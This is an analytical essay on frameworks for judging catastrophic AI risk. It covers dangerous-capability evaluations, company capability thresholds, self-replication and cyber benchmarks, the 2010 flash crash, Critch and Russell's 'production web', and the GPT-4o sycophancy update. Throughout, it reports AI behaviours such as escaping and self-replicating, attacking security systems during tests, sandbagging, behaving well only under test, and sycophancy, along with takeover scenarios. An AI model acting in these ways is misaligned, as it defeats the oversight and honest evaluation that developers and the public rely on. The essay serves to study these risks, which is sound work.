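Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to affect decisions from the start of development. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models for early signs of danger, and a worrying result could delay the run. The developer would test again during training, before release and after release. Outside researchers and auditors would also get access to the models, because a company has a stake in the results of its own tests.

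### Testing the parts of a rogue AI

The definition of a rogue AI covers both what a system pursues and what people can do to stop it. Testers can use the two questions to look for each part separately, before a system meets both.

Self-proliferation tests cover the escape of the system in the TASRA discussion. If that system behaved well until it had a chance to leave, it also needed situational awareness and some skill at deception, which are both on the list. Alignment evaluations cover whether it would adopt a goal of its own or resist a shutdown. How much harm it could then do depends on other capabilities, such as cyber-offence or weapons acquisition.

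A system may have one ingredient without the other. The agent in OpenAI's boat-racing game pursued the wrong goal but had no dangerous capability. A model that can break into well-protected computers but never does so without permission has the capability without the propensity. Neither is a rogue AI, so that category doesn't distinguish them, but their developers have different work to do. The first system's developers need to correct its training, while the second's need to control who uses the model and make sure its good behaviour lasts.

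The definition depends partly on whether people can stop a system, which no test of the model alone can establish because it also depends on the people. AISI's replication tests, for example, include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Stricter checks by banks and cloud companies would make it harder for the same model to spread. Shevlane and colleagues admit this kind of limitation, noting that civilization might prove less resilient to powerful AI than people expect.

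### Two meanings of "could"

Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI also concerns what a system could do. Both schemes apply before a system causes harm, and both put the burden of proof on whoever wants to call it safe. Bengio requires that the system's goals guarantee safety, while Shevlane and colleagues assume misuse or misalignment.

"Could" here, though, can mean either that a system is able to do something or that its goals don't rule it out. Bengio's argument needs both and treats them together, whereas a developer following the evaluation proposal would test them separately. The proposal is therefore more useful for existing models, while Bengio's argument applies to superintelligent systems that nobody has built or can test.

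The two schemes also classify some systems differently. A chatbot that gives a terrorist workable instructions for a biological weapon but never acts by itself is highly dangerous under the proposal, but it is not potentially rogue under Bengio's definition, which requires autonomy. The proposal also sets a lower threshold for harm. A disaster that killed 50,000 people would count as extreme, although it would kill fewer than one in every 100,000 people alive, far below the "large fraction" of humanity in Bengio's definition.

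### Structural risks and incompetent systems

Shevlane and colleagues leave two kinds of risk out of scope. The first is structural risk, where testing the model reveals less because so many of the causes are outside the model. The second is the risk from models that perform important tasks badly. If a hospital relied on a system that often got doses wrong, a very large number of patients might die, but the problem would be the system's lack of ability. Shevlane and colleagues think existing tests of accuracy and reliability suit this case better.

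These exclusions are reasonable for a paper about a new kind of test, but the first is hard to reconcile with the paper's standard for extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues count "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as extreme, along with the widespread disempowerment of the public and governments. Harms like these may well result from millions of ordinary uses of many models, without any misuse or misaligned system. The scheme covers them only when somebody misuses a persuasive model or the model itself manipulates people, so it has no evaluation to detect the rest, even though they also meet the standard for extreme harm.

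### From test results to capability thresholds

A test result changes little unless the developer has decided in advance how to respond. Capability thresholds are meant to settle that response by naming a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, METR was the first to propose such policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December.

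Anthropic tied its thresholds to "AI Safety Levels". Under the October 2024 version of its policy, which AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarizes, the models of the time needed level 2 safeguards. A model that could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or do AI research autonomously, would need level 3 safeguards.

Thresholds depend on good tests. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that some of its first-year evaluations left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The policy also required tests with a safety margin for a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and it conceded that current techniques could not predict one with confidence. It judged that these lapses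 had posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It includes these four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI systems could do | Part of Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on requests and answers, and access controls |
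| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | The same protections for a wider range of uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Public reports on capabilities, propensities and monitoring |
| Automated research in key fields | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete records of critical AI development, and systematic alignment assessments |

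The third threshold comes closest to describing a rogue AI, and it depends on more than capability. A system reaches it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could therefore be above the threshold inside an AI company and below it on a student's laptop. Anthropic's recommendations for showing that such a system is safe include evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. The second question in the 2023 proposal is also about propensity.

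Anthropic defines the fourth threshold unusually precisely. One way to reach it is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Even with exact definitions, it is hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

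Anthropic has also weakened the promise attached to the thresholds. It originally committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but crossing a threshold no longer guarantees the full response that Anthropic itself considers necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the pressure behind this change an AI race.

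OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets thresholds called High and Critical. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework again.

### Self-replication and biology since 2023

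Models' ability to replicate themselves, which the GPT-4 testers looked for, has grown quickly. AISI measures it with RepliBench, a set of tests covering four stages of replication: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

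These figures come from tests in controlled environments, often with simulated banks and cloud providers, and AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The tests also cover separate tasks rather than a whole escape, so a 60% success rate does not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet in six attempts out of ten. If replication needed four steps in a row, each with an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time. The chance would be higher if the model could retry after each failure, and lower if it set off an alarm.

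Because of this design, a failure is more informative than a success. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but does not claim that a model that can do them all could also replicate. A low score can therefore support an argument that a model is safe, while a high score mainly removes that support. AISI also defines self-replication as models copying themselves without an explicit instruction, but the benchmark gives models the task, so it measures only their ability to do it and not their propensity.

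AISI has found similar growth in biology. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment, some using a leading AI model and others only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if a hypothetical 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group had. Feasible instructions are still far from a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But the study addresses the first question by measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

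### A model that is dangerous before it has harmed anyone

The evaluation proposal best handles a model that has harmed nobody but could do great damage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

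A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. This was weak evidence because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and produced working exploits for them.

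On the day of the designation, Astra was not a rogue AI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because there was no sign that it was pursuing a goal against people's interests and OpenAI could still switch it off. Bengio's wider definition might include it, depending on whether cyberattacks could harm a large fraction of humanity. An analyst using TASRA would have to imagine a disaster first and then ask what OpenAI had expected. Under the 2023 proposal, Astra was highly dangerous as soon as its capabilities were sufficient for extreme harm, regardless of who might use it or why, so a regulator with a hundred models would know to inspect it early.

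Like the proposal, OpenAI's response distinguishes two ways Astra could cause severe harm, through malicious users and through unauthorized actions of its own. OpenAI tested the safeguards for each separately. In tests involving requests for help with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, the models were given very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

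From one model to the next, capability rose sharply while measured propensity fell. The word "rogue" can't describe this combination. It's too early to call Astra safe on this evidence, because OpenAI designed the tests and a zero in one simulated setting may not carry over to another. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

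The Critical designation delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but OpenAI still began releasing it on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Acting on a potential harm also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

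### Abilities missing from the list

A threshold can only warn of an ability that somebody thought to include. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every route to extreme harm, particularly with highly capable models that may find creative strategies.

Companies can also take an ability off the list. Persuasion was one of the nine capabilities in 2023, and OpenAI's first framework rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the 2025 version no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society as a whole has to respond to many aspects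 of persuasion, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He has a point, because a company that stops tracking an ability may not notice when its models become very good at it.

Of the nine capabilities, only weapons acquisition, cyber-offence and AI development have obvious counterparts among OpenAI's tracked areas. A defender of OpenAI's list could reply that a short list gets more thorough testing, and that skills such as long-horizon planning will show up in the cyber results. The second argument is plausible for planning but less so for political strategy.

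A more general measure might avoid the problem. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, and a better model would have a lower score.

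Measuring perplexity doesn't require a list of dangers, but the result doesn't show which dangers a model poses. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also conceded that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity may therefore help signal when more tests are needed, but it can't replace them.

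It is also hard to know in advance where to set a threshold. In 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical level for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". Astra reached that level less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version of the framework.

### Good behaviour under test

A more basic weakness of alignment evaluations is that a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and they include situational awareness among the dangerous capabilities partly for this reason. Even a model's honest statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

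The rule about highly dangerous models gives some protection because it assumes they are misaligned, however well they behave. But a model might also hide what it can do. AISI calls deliberate underperformance in tests "sandbagging", and by late 2025 had seen only limited evidence of it outside controlled environments. If a model sandbagged successfully, the answer to the first question would also be wrong, and the rule would never be applied. Anthropic's current policy warns that its systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

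Testers can underestimate a model's capabilities even when it isn't deceiving them, so a measured capability is best read as a minimum. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by improving the instructions and tools around it.

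Shevlane and colleagues suggest that testers try a wide range of situations, including traps in which bad behaviour would seem advantageous, and study a model's internal workings to check what it is pursuing. They also suggest that developers keep some tests secret and avoid training models to pass them, since a model may learn to look safe in the tests without being safe elsewhere. Even choosing training methods by their test results could, over time, favour methods that produce deceptive models.

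Outside evaluators can help with a different problem, which is that developers have an interest in good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organizations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This is close to the original question about propensity, and OpenAI will no longer be the only one answering it for its models.

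### Who would use the ability

The rule assumes misuse or misalignment without estimating how likely either is, although capability alone does not determine who will act. Two copies of a model therefore get the same classification even if one is in a locked laboratory and anyone can download the other. Shevlane and colleagues themselves note that well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

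The critic who found the Critical level so high also thought that biological and cyber misuse was a relatively low-stakes problem for models that a company runs on its own servers. People would probably misuse such a model on a small scale first, and the company could then withdraw it. This argument is weaker if a catastrophic attack comes without smaller ones first, and it fails for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. The argument depends on how a company releases a model and who uses it, which capability tests don't measure.

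The evaluation proposal gives a developer reasons to delay a release but, unlike TASRA, does not address who is accountable. It offers no way to divide the blame for later harm among the developer, the person who misused the model and the company that failed to protect its computers. Shevlane and colleagues recognise that a full assessment must also consider the setting in which people use a model, but they limit their proposal to the model's own properties.

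## Harm from many systems with no one in charge: the flash crash and the production web

Tests of a single model reveal little about harm that arises only when many systems interact. Critch and Russell give a real example of such harm, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted about 20 minutes.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the crash. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of the summary of their findings. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Markets were already nervous about European government debt, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

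At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the same group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

The 9% rule was safe only if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then raised the volume to 50,000 by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program would aim to sell 4,500,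 even though no new buyer had appeared.

The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. During those seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

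Many firms trading individual shares had designed their systems to pause after a sudden fall, so that people could check what was happening. These pauses were sensible for each firm, but together they removed buyers just when sellers needed them. Some trades went through at placeholder quotes far from any realistic price, and a few shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indices closed about 3% down. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by 60% or more from those at 2:40 p.m.

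Critch and Russell put the temporary loss at over $1 trillion and add that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. People did cancel the worst trades, but an automatic pause halted the fall in the E-Mini, so the case is better evidence for installing safeguards in advance than for relying on people to intervene.

### A large seller and a convicted trader

The regulators didn't name the mutual fund group, but officials confirmed to the press that it was Waddell & Reed (Los Angeles Times, 2010). Barclays Capital supplied the selling program, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings. One firm, or at most two, therefore seems responsible for the crash.

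CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and had an interest in defending it, objected that the sale was legitimate and consistent with market practice. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising again.

The 5% figure probably makes the sale look less important than it was, because so much of the trading was fast traders passing contracts to each other. The regulators also made a separate count of investors who were trading to change their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000. If it hadn't, and everyone else had behaved the same way, there would have been roughly enough buyers.

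The high-frequency traders, an obvious alternative culprit, seem to have traded as they always did. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-Mini trade to compare the crash with the three days before it. The relationship between price changes and these traders' buying and selling stayed the same when prices fell. They and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

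Five years later, prosecutors accused someone else, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He misled other traders about supply and demand by "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anybody can accept them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on the day of the crash. His orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-Mini market until he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall.

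Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He had spent four months in jail after his arrest, and the judge added only a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

His guilty plea does not establish what caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in the draft paper *The Flash Crash*, analysed the orders in the E-Mini market millisecond by millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing could have caused it. Most of his orders were too far from the current price to be likely to trade, and order imbalances that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They favoured the regulators' explanation, a nervous market combined with one very large and badly timed sale. They added that even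 if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen that his trading would have this effect. But they warned that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the trading programs involved.

### Which technology, and whose?

Sarao's conviction doesn't settle the first question in the TASRA tree, whether one group was accountable for creating the technology, because he was convicted of placing deceptive orders, not of creating the programs that reacted to them. Waddell & Reed's role is harder to classify because it depends on what "the technology" means. If it means the selling program, one firm configured it, presumably without expecting it to disrupt the whole market, and the crash is Type 2, "bigger than expected". If it means all the trading programs together, there is no unified creator and the crash is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.

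The tree doesn't specify how much technology to include, a difficulty that also arises in one of Critch and Russell's own stories. Scientists publish a program that predicts facts about people from data that is free or for sale, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants steal because they can't find work. The police use the same program and arrest more of the unemployed, which makes the predictions look right. The program has identifiable creators, but the story is in Type 1 because the harm depends on the combined effect of employers and police using it.

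An analyst could make the question more precise by listing the systems without which the harm would not have happened, then asking whether one group is accountable for all of them. For the flash crash, the list probably includes the selling program, the high-frequency traders' programs and the automatic pauses in the share market. No single group created all of these, so Critch and Russell's classification holds up. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, reached a similar view in *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that "there was no one culprit". A Type 1 harm can still involve individual fault. Sarao broke the law and Waddell & Reed arguably chose its settings badly, but neither was responsible for the whole crash.

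The classification also fits the remedies. After the crash, the SEC introduced automatic trading pauses for every share in the S&P 500, and CME Group called for uniform rules on price limits and pauses across markets. These measures can help whether the trigger is a clumsy seller or a dishonest one, and no matter who wrote the software. Punishing Sarao may deter other spoofers, but it doesn't prevent a firm with a lawful reason to sell from using a badly designed program.

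### How the production web closes

The flash crash was over so quickly that few people had time to depend on what had gone wrong. In Critch and Russell's fictional "production web", the harm develops over years, and people come to depend on the system that causes it. The story has four stages:

1. Management software spreads. Rival companies sell assistants that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software manage their staff directly. One version can also write software, including upgrades to the assistants. Goods become cheaper, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments.
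2. Automated firms come to prefer one another. They negotiate and deliver faster than firms in which a person has to approve each deal. Companies that insist on human workers can't match their prices, and eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed.
3. The loop of production closes. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing supply each other with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.
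4. People can't agree when to stop. Auditors find no records that they can read, and even company boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone sees the danger, people rely on these companies for basic needs, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running low.

In the best ending, people shut the web down and face decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, they fight the automated companies or die before they can organize a defence.

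The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, as their software has learned to do by imitating human business leaders. The harm doesn't require any of the systems to rebel, deceive its testers or escape from a laboratory. Critch and Russell compare the companies to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate.

A prisoner's dilemma helps explain why a company that sees the danger might continue anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses one to set out the case for a race between states to build human-level AI, and the same numbers can also describe two companies. If both keep people in charge, each gets 3 points. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both automate, each gets 2. Each company does better by automating whatever the other does (4 points instead of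 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both automate and get 2 points when they could have had 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject this picture of the race between states. They argue that racing is too dangerous to benefit even the likely winner, and that each side can influence what the other does. Their arguments are weaker for the production web. A state that causes a global catastrophe suffers from it too, whereas one company's decision to automate adds very little to the total harm. Thousands of companies would also find it harder to agree than two governments would.

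The third stage is the least convincing. Automated companies would still have legal owners, who could vote to change their direction, and governments could tax them, break them up or cut off their electricity. The story works only if all of these controls fail. Critch and Russell partly explain this by making the change gradual and the companies' records unreadable, but they give no reason why the facilities would be too secure for anyone to stop.

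### The dispute between Critch and Christiano

Critch published an earlier version of the story in March 2021, in the online post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "multipolar" world has many powerful AI systems instead of a single dominant one. An agent-agnostic process leads to much the same result whichever agents take part. If one company in the web refused to automate, for example, a competitor would take its place. Critch concluded that researchers should study such processes as well as the individual systems in them.

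Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center that year, disagreed in the comments. He accepted that people could lose control gradually, and had described such a future himself in 2019. But he thought the story was mainly about a failure to align the individual systems. An AI manager that really did what its owners wanted would not run their company in a way that eventually killed them. It would warn them and could help them negotiate with other owners. He also thought systems serving human interests could compete well, because they could accumulate wealth as fast as any others and spend it on people later.

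Critch agreed that looking after people would take very few resources in the long run. He disagreed about the early stages, when he thought even a modest advantage might let companies that ignored human values quickly outcompete the rest. He also thought the creators of these companies might fail to reach a bargain in time, even though nearly all of them would benefit from one.

The 2023 version of the story partly supports Christiano. Critch and Russell write that the companies' objectives turn out to be misaligned with humanity's long-term well-being, so better alignment research would presumably help.

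It might not be enough, though, because a system can serve its owner faithfully at other people's expense. For example, suppose 100 companies share a river. Each can gain 3 units of profit by taking extra water, which does 5 units of damage spread evenly over the 100 owners. An owner who takes the water gains 3 units and bears only 0.05 units of the damage, so a loyal AI manager would recommend taking it. If all 100 managers do so, each owner gains 3 units, loses 5 and ends up 2 units worse off.

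Christiano could reply that loyal managers would notice this and help their owners agree on a limit. They might, so much of the dispute depends on whether bargaining would work faster than competition. Neither Critch nor Christiano could settle that in 2021, and the production web isn't evidence either way, because it is a story whose ending Critch and Russell chose.

### Under the three schemes

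The flash crash is not a rogue-AI case, because no program had a goal hostile to people and a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in the E-Mini. Its closest match in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues is the accidental war between automated armies in the AI-race chapter. In both cases, fast systems react to each other before people can intervene. Leaving the flash crash out of the rogue-AI category is a small fault, since the AI-race chapter covers a similar danger.

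Whether the production web belongs in the rogue-AI category depends on what counts as a system. The web as a whole pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and people can't stop it, so it meets the definition if it counts as a single system. The individual companies are less clear cases, because each could probably be stopped if the others could replace what it supplied. Bengio's wider definition also fits the individual companies less clearly, because no single company's software need be able to harm a large part of humanity.

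The overview covers much of the story in its two accounts of a gradual handover, in the chapters on the AI race and on rogue AIs. Its passage on goal drift also allows for goals that emerge in a group. But an engineer who read only the definition of a rogue AI might still look for one system with bad goals and find many systems with ordinary goals.

TASRA puts both cases in Type 1, and its main advantage here is that it draws attention to the lack of anyone in charge of the whole. Critch and Russell propose a worldwide oversight body that would check whether people can still redirect or shut down the automated economy. They also mention that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research organization, proposed to the US Senate that companies report large AI projects, such as clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips or models with more than 100 billion parameters. But size is a poor guide to this kind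 of danger, since Waddell & Reed's program followed a rule that fits in one sentence. A reporting requirement would also have to apply widely, because rules in a few places may only affect where harmful algorithms operate, as Critch and Russell note about privacy law.

The extreme-risk evaluation proposal, which excludes structural risk, would have missed the flash crash. The selling program had none of the nine dangerous capabilities, and testing it alone would have shown that it sold contracts as instructed. The proposal does better with the production web, because software that runs companies and writes its own upgrades would probably have two of the nine, long-horizon planning and AI development. Testers could then warn that the software was powerful, but they could not tell that the companies using it had stopped needing people, because that depends on the pattern of trade.

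### Gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risk

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about companies to culture and government. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose much of their influence even if they keep their votes. A government that raises most of its money from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.

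Christiano's objection applies here too. People with loyal AI advisers could learn what was happening and get help to resist it. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is stronger if following such advice puts people at a disadvantage, since a person or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Another objection is that earlier waves of automation did not leave people powerless. But earlier machines still needed people to run them and do the work they couldn't, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that removes this need. They describe a plausible route to disaster but do not establish how likely it is or how long it would take.

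Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this danger separately from a takeover by misaligned AI. They call it "gradual aligned AGI takeover" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) because it could happen even if each system did what its users intended. They argue that the catastrophic risks they list rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. That is only partly true of these two, because anyone who thinks, like Christiano, that aligned systems would help people coordinate has reason to expect that solving alignment would reduce both.

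*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, is more useful for diagnosing particular failures. It distinguishes three kinds: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, in which agents with different goals make each other worse off; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. It also describes seven risk factors, including unstable feedback between agents, competitive selection for undesirable behaviour, and "emergent agency", in which a group acts as if it had a goal that none of its members has.

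The flash crash is a clear case of unstable feedback. The production web combines competitive selection with emergent agency, which makes the disagreement about rogue AI more precise. If the web acts like one agent, the definition of a rogue AI can apply to the group. If it is only a set of companies responding to the same incentives, "rogue" is misleading, and changing the incentives may work better than searching for a hidden goal. The scheme's factors overlap, so it works better as a checklist than as a way to assign each case to one category. Much of the evidence also comes from markets, simulations and fairly simple agents, which may be a poor guide to more advanced agents.

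Research in 2026 has not filled this gap. Uuk and colleagues set aside passive loss of control, the main kind involved in the production web and gradual disempowerment. AI agents that start their own sub-agents, as *No One to Blame* describes, would make responsibility in such a web even harder to trace. Responsibility is easier to assign when all the agents belong to one developer, as in the break-ins of 2026, because that company can answer for all of them.

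Company policies have a similar gap. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers thousands of firms adopting similar systems and trading mainly with one another. A developer could keep all its models below those thresholds and still sell an early version of the management assistant that the production web scenario begins with.

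## Harm from a popular product: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

A single company's product can do widespread harm just by pleasing its users. Critch and Russell tell two stories of this kind, and an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 resembled both.

### Two products that people liked

The first story is about a chatbot that helps people talk through personal stress. In a six-month trial, users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it. The makers then publish a free offline version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors". During the trial, someone who heard this might have briefly considered quitting a job. After the release, whole groups of friends hear it, find that they are all tempted to leave, and quit their jobs or colleges together. Unemployment rises and public education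 suffers.

The trial missed this effect because it hadn't recruited whole groups of friends. Checking single conversations would not have revealed it either, since the advice caused harm only when friends acted on it together. Critch and Russell put the story in Type 2, "bigger than expected". They suggest that such a system could predict how it will affect things outside its job, like employment, and avoid large effects. They admit that this may be very hard to learn, since even doctors and therapists need long training to know what they should leave alone.

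The second story is about an email assistant that makes its users anxious. It drafts replies and privately explains why each one might be wise. When Julia invites a user to a party, the assistant suggests asking to arrive late. It adds that the user doesn't need to mention an earlier plan with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous. The assistant counts each suggestion sent as positive feedback, and nervous users send more of them. By the time everyone notices, years later, many people have become deeply distrustful. Critch and Russell put this story in Type 3, "worse than expected", because the company intended its product to have a large, beneficial effect.

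### Five days in April

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI was describing its own mistake in both, but the second includes details that reflect badly on the company, which makes those details easier to believe.

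OpenAI first trains its models on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

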